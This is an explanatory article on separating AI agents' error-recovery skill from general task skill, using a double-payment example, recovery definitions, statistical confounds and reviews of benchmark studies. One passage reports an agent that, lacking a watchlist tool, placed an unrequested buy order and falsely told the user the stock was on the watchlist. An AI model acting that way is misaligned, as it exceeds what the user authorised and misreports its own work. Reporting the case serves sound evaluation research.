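# Separating error-recovery skill from general capability in agent evaluations

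## What recovery from an error means in an agent run

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps, together with the software that runs it. For example, an agent can book a flight. Its actions can make things worse, and its later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Error recovery is the work an agent does after something has gone wrong to get the run back on course and, ideally, finish the task.

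Evaluators want to measure an agent's ability to recover from errors separately from its general capability. Most benchmarks start every run from a clean state and record whether the agent reached the goal. Recovery tests start from an error, or introduce one during the run, and count how often the agent still reaches the goal. This count is easy to produce but hard to interpret, because an agent can score well by being good at repairing errors or simply by being good at the task.

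### Model, harness and trajectory

The model inside an agent only produces text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, such as to look up an invoice or send an email. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, until the model's output marks the task as finished or the run hits a limit. The harness, as defined in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call, when a run may stop and how the system recovers from failures.

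A harness can do part of the recovery itself. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) describe a wrapper around each tool call. When a reply is unclear, the wrapper checks whether the action already took effect and retries only if it did not. It does not tell the model that anything was in doubt. An agent with this wrapper may score very well on recovery without its model contributing anything, so a fair comparison of two models uses the same harness for both. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent always means evaluating the harness and the model together.

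After a run, evaluators have the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. They also need the outcome, the state of the world at the end, because the trajectory may not match it. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

### A payment whose confirmation never arrives

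Suppose a firm tells an agent to pay a supplier's $400 invoice exactly once and then mark it as paid in the accounts. The agent finds the invoice, checks the amount and calls the payment tool. The payment service moves the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only a timeout and has to decide whether to pay again.

An agent that sees a timeout can't tell from it what happened to its request. In *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, Leach lists three possibilities for any call between two computers: the connection never opened, the call broke off partway through the work, or the work succeeded but the reply was lost, which engineers call a lost acknowledgement. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) adds a worse one, in which the request is still in transit and will take effect later. Lost acknowledgements are the main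 fault that agents face in *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026).

If the agent pays again and the first payment went through, the supplier gets $800. If it moves on and the first payment failed, the invoice stays unpaid. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes the general pattern: a client can easily act at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by sending requests until a confirmation comes, and acting exactly once is harder. The agent does have better options than guessing:

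- It can look at the list of recent payments and resend only if the payment is missing.
- It can wait a while before it looks.
- It can ask a person in the finance department.
- It can resend the request with the same idempotency key, a unique label that it attached to the first attempt. A server that meets the label a second time returns the stored result and moves no money.

*Advanced error handling*, the payment company Stripe's guide for developers, gives precise rules for the last of these. The client should retry with the same key and details within 24 hours of the original request. After that, it should find out what happened before doing anything else. With a new key, the server would treat the retry as a second payment.

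Checking whether a payment went through before sending it again usually works, but Li shows that it cannot always work. Suppose the first request times out and the list of payments doesn't show it. If the request was lost, an agent that is certain to finish the task must at some point resend the payment. If the request is merely slow and will arrive after that point, the agent will have seen the same timeout and the same list, so it will still resend and the supplier will be paid twice. Better judgement cannot prevent this, because nothing the agent can see before resending distinguishes the two cases. A known upper limit on the delay would help, since the agent could wait it out, and so would an idempotency key.

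Whether an agent recovers from an error depends partly on what its tools allow, so a low score may reflect the tools' limits.

### Errors, faults and clean runs

For recovery, an error is any event that takes a run off a path to the goal, whatever its cause. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as an incorrect state of the system that may lead to failure, but the two definitions cover mostly the same events. A fault is an error that an experimenter introduces on purpose, such as a timeout caused by making the payment service drop its reply.

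The clean success rate is the share of clean runs, meaning runs with no fault, that reach the goal. The faulted success rate is the share of all runs with a fault that reach it. Both have to be measured over repeated runs, because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. The experimenter also has to check exposure, meaning whether the agent met the fault. For example, if the fault is a lost payment confirmation, an agent that never finds the invoice never calls the payment tool, so the fault did not cause its failure.

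The payment case can involve both a fault and an error by the agent. The timeout is the fault. If the agent responds by paying a second time, it makes an error of its own, and the second call returns an ordinary success message. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) stresses this difference in visibility. A fault usually produces a failure or a missing reply, whereas an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line is told that the change succeeded. An agent that handles timeouts well may therefore still miss its own errors.

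Some errors also cannot be undone. Dokme and colleagues describe an agent that a user had asked to add a stock to a watchlist. With no watchlist tool available at that point, the agent placed a buy order for one share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading system could cancel the order but not remove it, so no later action could restore the order book to what it should have been. Fixability is whether any permitted sequence of actions can undo an error from the state in which it left things. Leaving an unfixable error in place is not evidence that an agent is bad at repair.

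### What recovery covers

To deal with errors, an agent must avoid them, notice them, undo them and still finish the task. In the payment case, the agent avoids a later double charge by attaching a key to the first request. It notices the error by recognizing that the payment may have gone through despite the timeout, or by spotting two entries of $400 in the payment list. It undoes the error by getting the extra $400 back, and finishes the task by marking the invoice as paid.

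Recovery begins after an error has occurred, so it doesn't include avoiding errors. It consists mainly of noticing the error and undoing it. Complete recovery, a more demanding form, also requires finishing the task. Definitions vary between authors, though. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) defines error recovery as the capacity to detect, contain and correct failures, and applies the term to a system's design features, such as built-in retries and fallback procedures, rather than to how its runs turn out.

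An agent can fix an error without any sign of having noticed it. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that has already established which of two products meets the user's requirements, but keeps switching between their pages until it eventually picks the right one. The trajectory contains no diagnosis of the problem. For this reason, they record the moment of recognition separately from the moment of recovery. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, likewise uses one score for whether the agent explicitly recognises a problem in the work it takes over and others for how much of the task it then completes.

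The distinction that causes most trouble is the one between undoing an error and finishing the job. Correction means that the error itself is gone. Complete recovery means that the error is gone and the agent has also met the task and its other requirements. Say the agent has paid the supplier twice. It could then go on in several ways:

| What the agent does next | Duplicate undone? | Task done? | Result |
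|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the second payment refunded and marks the invoice as paid | Yes | Yes | Complete recovery |
| Gets the second payment refunded, then hands the rest to a colleague | Yes | No | Correction only |
| Marks the invoice as paid and leaves the duplicate | No | Yes, if the test only looks for a payment and a marked invoice | No recovery, though the run may pass |
| Gets both payments refunded and marks the invoice as paid | Yes | No | New damage: the valid payment has gone |

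The third row shows why task success is a poor proxy for recovery. A test that checks only whether the supplier has been paid will pass a run that paid twice. Duan and colleagues instead count an error as recovered once the agent has resolved it locally, whether or not the task succeeds. Their recovery rate, the number of repaired errors divided by all errors, is in that sense a rate of correction.

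Researchers can choose what to include under "other requirements". Dokme and colleagues ask that the rest of the protected data stay intact and, where there is a user, that the agent follow the applicable policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the error at some point. Li is stricter about the money and counts every extra execution as a duplicate, even if the agent later reverses it, because a refunded charge was still a charge. By that standard, even the first row of the table does not qualify. None of these definitions is wrong, but readers comparing recovery rates across studies need to know which one each study used.

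### Better at repair, or better at the task?

If model A recovers from lost confirmations more often than model B in the same harness, one explanation is that A checks the payment list and B pays without checking it. Another is that B handles the timeout well but then copies the wrong invoice number into the accounts, a mistake it also often makes when nothing times out. In the second case, A is only better at the task. Either explanation could produce the same raw recovery rate, which is the share of errors or faulted runs that end well, with no adjustment for general skill.

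General skill, or general capability, here means how well an agent does the work when nobody has interfered with it, usually measured by the clean success rate. It may overlap a good deal with repair. For example, checking whether a payment went through is much like looking up an invoice to see what to pay. If repair turns out to be only ordinary competence applied after an error, a separate score for it would be redundant.

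Anthropic notes that mistakes in an agent's run can spread and compound. A longer run gives them more room to do so. If recovery follows general skill, people choosing a model for long tasks can pick the one with the best ordinary results, but otherwise they need a separate test of recovery.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* describes data built to train models to recover from errors. If a model recovers more often after such training, its trainers will want to know whether it learned to repair errors or just got more practice at the tasks. One way to investigate is to also run the model from an untouched starting state, as that project does.

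Forecasting an agent's reliability also requires separating how often it makes errors from how often it repairs them, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose each step of a run goes wrong with probability *e*, and the agent repairs each error with probability *r*, independently of everything else. The chance of getting through *n* steps with no unrepaired error is then (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. With an error in 2% of steps and no repair, an agent gets through 100 steps about 13% of the time. If it repairs half its errors, that rises to 37%, and if it repairs nine in ten, 82%. An agent that errs in only 1% of steps and never repairs anything also reaches 37%, so on 100-step tasks it looks identical to the one that repairs half its errors. In an environment where no error can be undone, however, the agent that relied on repair drops to about 13%, while the other stays at 37%. *Recoverability Has a Law*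 (2026) attempts to make recoverability predictable, which requires the same separation.

Researchers have four main methods for pulling repair and general skill apart:

- They count only the tasks that the agent solves in a paired clean run, and ask what share of those it still solves with the fault; this is the conditional recovery rate.
- They start every agent from a matched state, one saved environment and history that already contains the error, so that all of them face the same problem.
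- They add a corrected-state control, a run that starts from the same point after the experimenter has repaired the error, to see how much of the remaining failure has nothing to do with repair.
- They build scores out of these comparisons, for example by subtracting one success rate from another or dividing the two, and rank agents by the result.

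## Why a raw recovery rate rises with general skill

An agent that is better at the task will usually have a higher raw recovery rate, even if it is no better at repair. General skill gets into the rate in three ways:

- Some runs with a fault fail because the agent could not have done the task even without the fault.
- An agent that repairs the fault still has to finish the task, and a weaker agent is more likely to go wrong in the steps that remain.
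- Repairing an error takes much of the same reading, planning and tool use as doing the task.

Hopeless tasks and later mistakes distort the measurement, but a better experiment can remove these distortions. The overlap between recovery skill and general skill would remain even under perfect measurement, because it is a property of the agents. When researchers count the errors that agents make on their own, the recovery rate also depends on which errors each agent makes, because some are easier to fix than others.

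### Tasks that were out of reach anyway

Suppose an evaluator sorts the tasks in a test by whether the agent can do them when nothing goes wrong. Let S stand for success, F for a run with a fault, and "can" and "cannot" for the two groups of tasks. By the law of total probability, the overall rate is the average of the rates in the two groups, weighted by their size:

P(S | F) = P(S | F, can) × P(can) + P(S | F, cannot) × P(cannot)

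The left side is the faulted success rate. On the right, P(can) is the share of tasks the agent can do without a fault, which depends on general skill. P(S | F, can), the success rate with a fault on those tasks, is the term most relevant to recovery.

If two agents each pass half of the faulted tasks they can do without faults, and none of the others, they cope equally well with faults. But if one can do 90% of the tasks without faults and the other 50%, their faulted success rates are 45% and 25%, so the first looks nearly twice as good at recovery. The "cannot" term is zero in this example, but it can be positive, because an agent that passes a task only some of the time may fail the clean run and pass the faulted one.

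Results from Sah and colleagues show the size of the effect. They ran 2,880 pairs of runs with two small open-weight models, each pair made up of a clean run and a run in which a confirmation went missing. The agents succeeded in 2,406 clean runs (83.54%) and 1,124 faulted runs (39.03%). Every faulted success was in a pair whose clean run also succeeded, so the "cannot" term was zero and the faulted success rate within the "can" group was 1,124 out of 2,406, or 46.72%. Multiplying that rate by the clean success rate of 83.54% gives the overall faulted success rate of 39.03%.

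The gap of almost eight points between 39% and 47% comes from the 474 pairs whose clean run failed, which the conditional recovery rate leaves out. One storage task accounts for about half of these pairs, since no agent completed it in any of 240 clean runs.

### Mistakes made after the repair

Even on tasks the agent can do, success in a run with a fault depends on more than repairing that fault. In the earlier simple model, an agent that errs with probability *e* at each step and repairs each error with probability *r* gets through *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

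In this formula, *e* and *r* affect task success only through the product *e*(1 − *r*), which is the rate of lasting errors, those the agent makes and doesn't repair. Suppose one agent errs in 5% of steps and repairs 60% of its errors, while another errs in 10% of steps and repairs 80%. Both have a lasting-error rate of 2%, so both succeed on 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of 20-step tasks. An agent that errs in half of its steps and repairs 96% of its errors would match them. Because all three have the same success rate at every task length, we can't use task success to distinguish a careful agent from one that is good at repair.

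This ambiguity has already affected how researchers read data on long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) reanalysed data from the research organisation METR on how agents' success rates fall as tasks take humans longer. A constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time fits the data roughly as well as METR's own curve. Ord took this as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But in the simple model, an agent that repairs 80% of its errors also has a constant chance of failing at each step, so a curve of this shape gives no information about *r*.

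The same difficulty affects *Recoverability Has a Law*, whose "recovery rate" is the probability that a whole run succeeds. Its efficiency score divides that probability by a term that grows with the run's cost. The paper uses the score to predict an agent's excess loss compared with the best available policy, and the predictions came within 5% for models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. But the score doesn't separate error repair from overall success. The two agents in the 20-step example would get the same score if their runs cost the same, although one repairs far more of its errors.

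To separate *e* from *r*, an evaluator has to look at the errors themselves, either by reading trajectories or by introducing a fault. Introducing a fault still doesn't separate them if the evaluator then only counts successful runs. Suppose the fault arrives with 15 steps left and two agents each repair errors 70% of the time, but one errs in 2% of its later steps and the other in 10%. Each agent's chance of finishing is *r* × (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))¹⁵, which is 0.7 × 0.914, or 64%, for the first and 0.7 × 0.633, or 44%, for the second. Their raw recovery rates differ by 20 points even though they are equally good at repair.

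The distortion grows with the amount of work left after the fault:

| Steps left after the fault | Finishing rate, agent that errs in 2% of steps | Finishing rate, agent that errs in 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 60% |
| 15 | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 52% | 15% |

A raw recovery rate can also reverse the ranking of two agents by repair skill. With 15 steps left, an agent that repairs 60% of its errors but errs in only 1% of steps finishes 56% of runs, so it would rank above the agent that repairs 70% and finishes 44%.

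Evaluators can avoid this by counting local repairs, as Duan and colleagues do, because what happens after the repair then doesn't affect the count. They can also add a corrected-state control to estimate the 0.914 and 0.633 directly.

### Errors that make further errors more likely

The simple model assumes that steps are independent, that every error has the same chance of repair, and that no error is irreversible. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real agents.

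*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects published evidence that agents are more likely to go wrong after an error than before it, so their steps are not independent. GPT-4's code edits in the SWE-agent system eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that drop may reflect hard tasks, on which failed edits are common. A comparison on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, is more convincing because it accounts for the model and the task. When an agent's tool call strayed from the usual path, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray.

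Correcting a recovery rate with the error rate from an agent's clean runs can underestimate its recovery skill, because the agent may err more often after a fault. Suppose an agent errs in 2% of steps in clean runs but in 10% of steps after a fault, and repairs 70% of errors throughout. With 15 steps left, it finishes 44% of faulted runs. An evaluator who assumed that the 2% rate still applied would estimate that the agent repairs only about 51% of errors.

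Differences between tasks can make errors look dependent when they are not. Say an agent never makes a lasting error on half of its tasks and makes one in 4% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is 2% per step, but it succeeds on 72% of 20-step tasks and 51% of 100-step tasks, compared with 67% and 13% if the rate were 2% on every task. Almost all of its long successes come from the easy half, so a plot of success against length would make the agent seem to become more reliable as it goes on.

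This may be what has happened with METR's data. Ord has dropped his constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and now thinks agents' failure rates fall over the course of a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success-versus-length curves can't establish such a decline, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same kind of curve.

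Zhao's solution is to use repeated runs. The more success depends on which task an agent gets, the more often two runs of the same task will have the same outcome. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell within a task. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, there was evidence against a level or falling rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that runs of the same task are independent. Zhao suggests running each task many times at several lengths and injecting errors, to separate differences between tasks from the effect of earlier errors and from recovery.

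General skill doesn't lower every kind of later error, and stronger agents may also fail in their own ways on long tasks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-source models on tasks that would take a human from a few minutes to more than two hours. The most capable models had the highest rates of "meltdowns", in which an agent's sequence of tool calls suddenly becomes disorganised. Their rates reached 19%, which the researchers attribute to these models' more ambitious plans.

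Researchers can test for independence instead of assuming it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a method that groups the steps of recorded runs into a few types of state and estimates how often an agent moves from each type to the others, to success or to failure. The method also tests whether the next state depends on more than the current one and whether the rates drift during a run. It treats a repair as one of many paths through the states and has no separate parameter for it, so the fitted model estimates an agent's overall reliability but not how much of that reliability comes from repair.

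A constant error rate is sometimes a fair assumption. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the error rate per step stayed stable as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle grew. Unlike most office work, that puzzle consists of many small moves of the same kind.

### Errors that are harder to repair than others

A single repair probability is also a simplification. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. An agent's *r* is thus an average over the errors it faces, and its chance of repairing some of them can be zero. Dokme and colleagues had 57 saved errors from one benchmark that they had shown could be fixed. Twelve of these were not corrected by any model, whatever help it received.

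Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, comes closest to the simple model, but splits repair into catching an error and fixing it, and allows for repairs that do harm. The chance that a step ends up correct is

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here p is the chance that the step is initially correct, c is the chance that a checker catches an error, and r is the chance of fixing an error once caught. The checker raises a false alarm on a correct step with probability f, and the needless fix breaks the step with probability b. Without false alarms, this is the simple model with repair probability *cr*.

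Dastidar measured these rates on 400 spreadsheet tasks in a commercial product. The checker caught about 20% of errors and the system fixed about 75% of those, so it repaired roughly 15% of errors. False alarms did no observed damage. If 5% of steps go wrong, repairing 15% of the errors raises success on a ten-step task only from 60% to 65%. Needless fixes that broke about 0.8% of correct steps would cancel that gain. The measured rates come from a company's study of its own system and are for whole tasks rather than single steps. They also describe the harness more than the main model, because a separate small model did the checking.

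General skill also matters during long repairs, because a more skilled agent is less likely to make new errors along the way. Duan and colleagues found that the typical recovery took two steps for every model they tested, but the longest, on tasks in a desktop environment, took 78. An agent with a lasting-error rate of 0.6% per step gets through 78 steps without another lasting error 63% of the time, while an agent with a rate of 3% does so only 9% of the time. Repairs also do not always last. Dokme and colleagues gave open-weight models a repair plan, and in 10 of the 57 runs where the model corrected the error, it later undid the correction.

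### Errors with no way back

In the simple model, an agent that repairs every error always succeeds. But if one error in five is irreversible, an agent that errs in 5% of steps and repairs every reversible error completes only 82% of 20-step tasks. It can do better only by making fewer irreversible errors, which depends on how well it does the task. Noticing a mistake quickly may not help either. In the cases where Dokme and colleagues could establish exactly when an error became impossible to correct, it was at the mistaken action itself.

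Other errors become permanent only if the agent leaves them too long. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step in their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. With no repair, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing a contaminated run, that share rises to about 60%.

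In this model, the chance that an agent eventually repairs an error is its chance of repair per step divided by the sum of the per-step chances of repair and permanent failure. In the illustration, that is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.05), or 83%. In a less forgiving environment, with a 25% chance of permanent failure per step instead of 5%, the same agent would repair only half of its errors.

A scoring rule can have the same effect as an unforgiving environment. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built a model with separate repair rates for malformed calls, which the system rejects, and calls that run but are wrong. They tested it on chains of up to eight tool calls, each using the result of the one before. The scorer compared every call with a fixed reference answer, but after a wrong call the agent held a wrong number and could not work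 out the reference numbers from it. None of 580 steps that followed a mistake matched the reference again, and an agent that corrected a fifth of its mistakes would have produced the same result as one that corrected none.

When the researchers instead gave credit for continuing correctly from the number the agent had, earlier mistakes reduced accuracy by 15% and 32% for the two models they could assess, compared with 100% under the original scoring. Most of the apparent failure to recover therefore came from the scoring method.

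### Skills that repair shares with the task

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and knew the exact *e* and *r* of every agent, agents with a low *e* would probably still tend to have a high *r*. To repair an error, an agent has to read what its tools return, work out what happened, plan a fix and carry it out with more tool calls, and it needs the same abilities when nothing has gone wrong.

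Wang and colleagues offer some support for this in a study of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In many of these runs, then, the agents lacked the ability to notice a conflict in the available information and use it, which ordinary tasks also require. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents acted on such evidence and succeeded. A language model annotated the runs.

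For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by another model. They noted large improvements in tool use, in reasoning and coding, and in adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. Their reading of the transcripts can't show whether better tool use caused better adaptation or whether both came from better training.

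Because recovery and general task performance share skills, a correlation between recovery scores and clean success rates across models is hard to interpret. The recovery scores may still contain general task skill, as in the 64% and 44% example, where both agents had the same *r*, or the better models may also be better at repair.

A raw recovery rate can also fall as general skill rises. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of three models that had to correct their own errors without outside help. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model was right 94% of the time and corrected 16.7%. One plausible explanation is that the strongest model had avoided the mistakes that are easy to fix.

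## Recovery rates from errors agents make on their own

Evaluators can measure recovery without introducing faults by marking each error an agent makes in ordinary runs and calculating the share it later repairs. The errors are ones that agents really make, and a repair still counts if the agent makes another mistake afterward. However, each agent makes its own errors, so two agents' recovery rates are based on different sets of problems.

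### How a better agent can have a lower rate

Suppose that two agents attempt the same tasks, and that every error they make is either easy to repair, like a mistyped command that produces a clear error message, or hard to repair, like a misread instruction that produces no error message.

| Agent | Easy errors made | Share repaired | Hard errors made | Share repaired | Overall recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
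| Weak | 80 | 90% | 20 | 30% | 78% |
| Strong | 10 | 95% | 20 | 40% | 58% |

The strong agent repairs a larger share of both easy and hard errors, but its overall recovery rate is 20 percentage points lower than the weak agent's. It avoids most of the easy errors, so hard errors make up two-thirds of its total, compared with a fifth of the weak agent's. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A user would still be better off with the strong agent, which leaves about 12 errors unrepaired, while the weak one leaves 22.

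If the evaluator knows which errors are easy, they can apply both agents' repair rates for easy and hard errors to the same mix of errors. On the weak agent's mix, the strong agent would repair 84% and the weak agent 78%. On the strong agent's mix, they would repair 58% and 50%. In real trajectories, though, errors have no difficulty labels. The evaluator can't call an error hard just because the agent failed to repair it, since the label would then depend on the outcome being measured.

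The distortion can also favour the stronger agent. If the weak agent learned to avoid 15 of its 20 hard errors and nothing else changed, its recovery rate would rise from 78% to 86% even though it was no better at repairing errors.

### Strong agents at the bottom and at the top

In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps through the screen. Their benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in ten apps. They ran eleven models on every task, once with a short instruction and once with detailed steps, for a total of 3,718 runs. For each app, they mapped the screens and the actions that link them as a graph, and marked the part that leads to the goal. An agent deviates when it leaves that part and recovers when it returns. AI systems labelled the steps with the help of screen recordings, and human experts checked a sample.

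These are the results for four of the models with detailed instructions:

| Model | Tasks completed | Steps that were deviations | Deviations followed by a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 12.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.8% | 7.4% | 68.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 16.6% | 33.1% | 82.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10.1% | 51.5% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks of the eleven models and had the lowest return rate, with both kinds of instruction. GUI-Owl, a small model built for operating screens, completed a quarter as many tasks and had the highest return rate with detailed instructions. This fits the worked example if GPT-5.6 Sol avoids the simple wrong turns and GUI-Owl makes many of them. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how hard each deviation was to undo, so their data can't confirm that explanation.

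The graph may also have counted some sensible moves as deviations. With short instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 63.9% of tasks but on average only 62.6% of the transitions that the graph marked as required, so at least some of its successful runs must have skipped some of these transitions.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GTAGym*, found the opposite pattern. They rebuilt missions from the video game Grand Theft Auto V as 150 short tasks, ran six models on each, then searched the 900 trajectories by hand for the first error that mattered to the task. An error counted as repaired if, within the next ten decisions, the agent either finished the task or made progress in two consecutive steps. It counted as unrepaired if the recording ended too early or the evidence was unclear. They could identify and classify a first error in 565 runs, and the agents repaired 179 of those errors (31.7%).

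Counting only the first error in each run keeps a run with a dozen errors from weighing more than a run with one, but some first errors are still harder to repair than others. Agents repaired 19.6% of perception errors, such as confusing two markers on the map, 30.2% of planning errors, 35.5% of failures to adjust to a changing situation, and 36.3% of errors in the size or direction of an input, such as steering too far.

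Because Chen and colleagues published a repair rate for every model on each of these four kinds, it is possible to apply the remedy from the worked example. The last column below applies each model's four rates to the combined mix of all 565 errors:

| Model | Tasks completed | First errors repaired | Repaired with a common mix of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 66.4% | 65.7% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 66.0% | 49.3% | 43% |
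| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38.9% | 24.0% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.8% | 22.2% | 22% |
| Kimi-K3 | 28.4% | 21.6% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.2% | 25.6% | 24% |

The two strongest models stay far ahead after the correction, so differences in the mix of the four kinds of error don't explain their lead. The correction is rough because each kind contains both easy and hard errors, and some of the rates are probably based on few cases. For example, GPT-6-Astra repaired 100% of its planning errors, and GPT-6.1-Sol repaired none of its perception errors. The completion rates are also averages over three sets of runs, whereas the recovery rates come from one set.

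In this table, models that completed more tasks did not always have higher recovery rates. The two strongest models completed almost the same share of tasks, but their recovery rates differed by 16 points. Qwen3.8-27B completed the fewest tasks but had the third-highest recovery rate.

The two studies may disagree partly because they define recovery differently. In GraceBench, an agent recovers by returning to a screen on the right path, which may take a single press of the back button. In GTAGym, it has to make progress on the task or finish it, so the recovery rate also depends on general skill, which favours strong agents.

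### Repaired errors and finished tasks

Several studies compare runs in which the agent repaired its errors with runs in which it did not. In *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026), Snorkel AI, which offers datasets and training environments to AI developers, analyzed its own coding benchmark. It used a language model to find and label about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs by eight models. Successful runs averaged 2.09 errors and failed runs 2.71, but agents repaired 95.0% of the errors in successful runs and only 73.5% in failed ones. Snorkel AI concluded that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates success from failure.

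Most of the difference in unrepaired errors between successful and failed runs comes from their repair rates. Successful runs ended with about 0.10 unrepaired errors and failed runs with about 0.72. If the failed runs had contained as few errors as the successful ones but still repaired 73.5% of them, they would have ended with 0.55.

But the comparison is partly circular. If an error makes the task impossible and the agent never repairs it, the run fails by definition, so failed runs must contain more unrepaired errors. Some of those errors also had little to do with the agent. Agents repaired 85% of errors in using commands but only 35% of network errors, and 16% of the 38 cases in which the system could not find a server by its name. Some of these errors may not have been fixable.

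Duan and colleagues report a similar pattern. They collected 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks, and two language models marked the errors independently. Three researchers then checked every label, and where the two models had disagreed, they went back to the whole trajectory and settled the labels together. They found 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725. They could compare repair with task success in 727 runs that contained errors:

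- When the agent repaired every error, 60.0% of runs completed the task.
- When it repaired none, 20.6% did.
- When it repaired some but not all, 18.0% did.

These figures don't show that repairing errors triples an agent's chance of success. Tasks that are easy to finish probably also produce errors that are easy to repair, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the task or the model. The groups also differ in how many errors their runs contain. A run needs at least two errors to be partially repaired, which may be why partial repair looks no better than no repair.

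The same problem affects another of their findings. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. That may be true, but the first repair also shows that the agent can fix that type of error. An agent that learned nothing would show the same difference if some types were easier for it than others. To tell whether agents learn from the first repair, one would have to compare the repair rate for the later errors with the rate for errors of the same type that an agent met for the first time.

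Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, linked recovery to success with much less evidence. They compared two agents built on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, on the 812 tasks of the WebArena benchmark. One agent chose each action after looking at the current page, and the other wrote a full plan first. The researchers did 794 of the tasks themselves and recorded their steps. They counted a deviation whenever an agent's step didn't match the current human step, and a recovery whenever a later action matched one of the next human steps. A language model judged whether the steps matched.

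The step-by-step agent recovered from 36% of its deviations and completed 38.41% of the tasks. The planning agent recovered from 31% and completed 36.29%. Shahnovsky and Dror take the closeness of each agent's two rates as a sign that recovery tends to coincide with finishing the task. But one rate is a share of deviations and the other a share of tasks, so there is no reason to expect them to be equal, and their closeness doesn't show whether recovery and completion happened in the same runs. The better agent did better on both measures, but with only two agents, that is weak evidence too. A table of individual runs, sorted by whether the agent recovered and whether it succeeded, would show how often the two coincide.

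Their other results weaken the reading further:

- The step-by-step agent matched 82% of the human steps but finished only 38% of the tasks, so following the human path often wasn't enough.
- The agents took 15 and 20 steps on average where the human took eight. Many of the extra steps would count as deviations, including harmless ones and valid alternative routes.
- None of the success rates for individual websites is above 13%, and figures that low can't average to 38% or 36%. At least some of the success rates must therefore be wrong or mislabelled.

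### Comparing agents on the same tasks

An agent may have a high recovery rate because it made its errors on easy tasks. Duan and colleagues dealt with this by also comparing three models only on the desktop tasks where all three had made errors. The errors per run below follow from their counts of runs and errors:

| Model | Errors per run | Unrepaired errors per run | Repaired, all desktop tasks | Repaired, shared tasks |
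|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 1.05 | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 60.9% | 52.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 20.3 points ahead of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all tasks and 20.6 points ahead on the shared ones, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain the gap. The choice matters more for Kimi K2.5, which was 5 points behind Sonnet 4.5 on all tasks and almost 12 points behind on the shared ones. Presumably Kimi repaired many errors on easier tasks, where at least one of the other models made no errors.

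Kimi also made fewer errors per run than Sonnet 4.5 and left slightly fewer unrepaired, despite its lower recovery rate. The count of unrepaired errors is therefore more useful than the recovery rate for choosing between the two for this kind of work. This count is the lasting-error rate of the simple two-parameter model, measured over a whole run.

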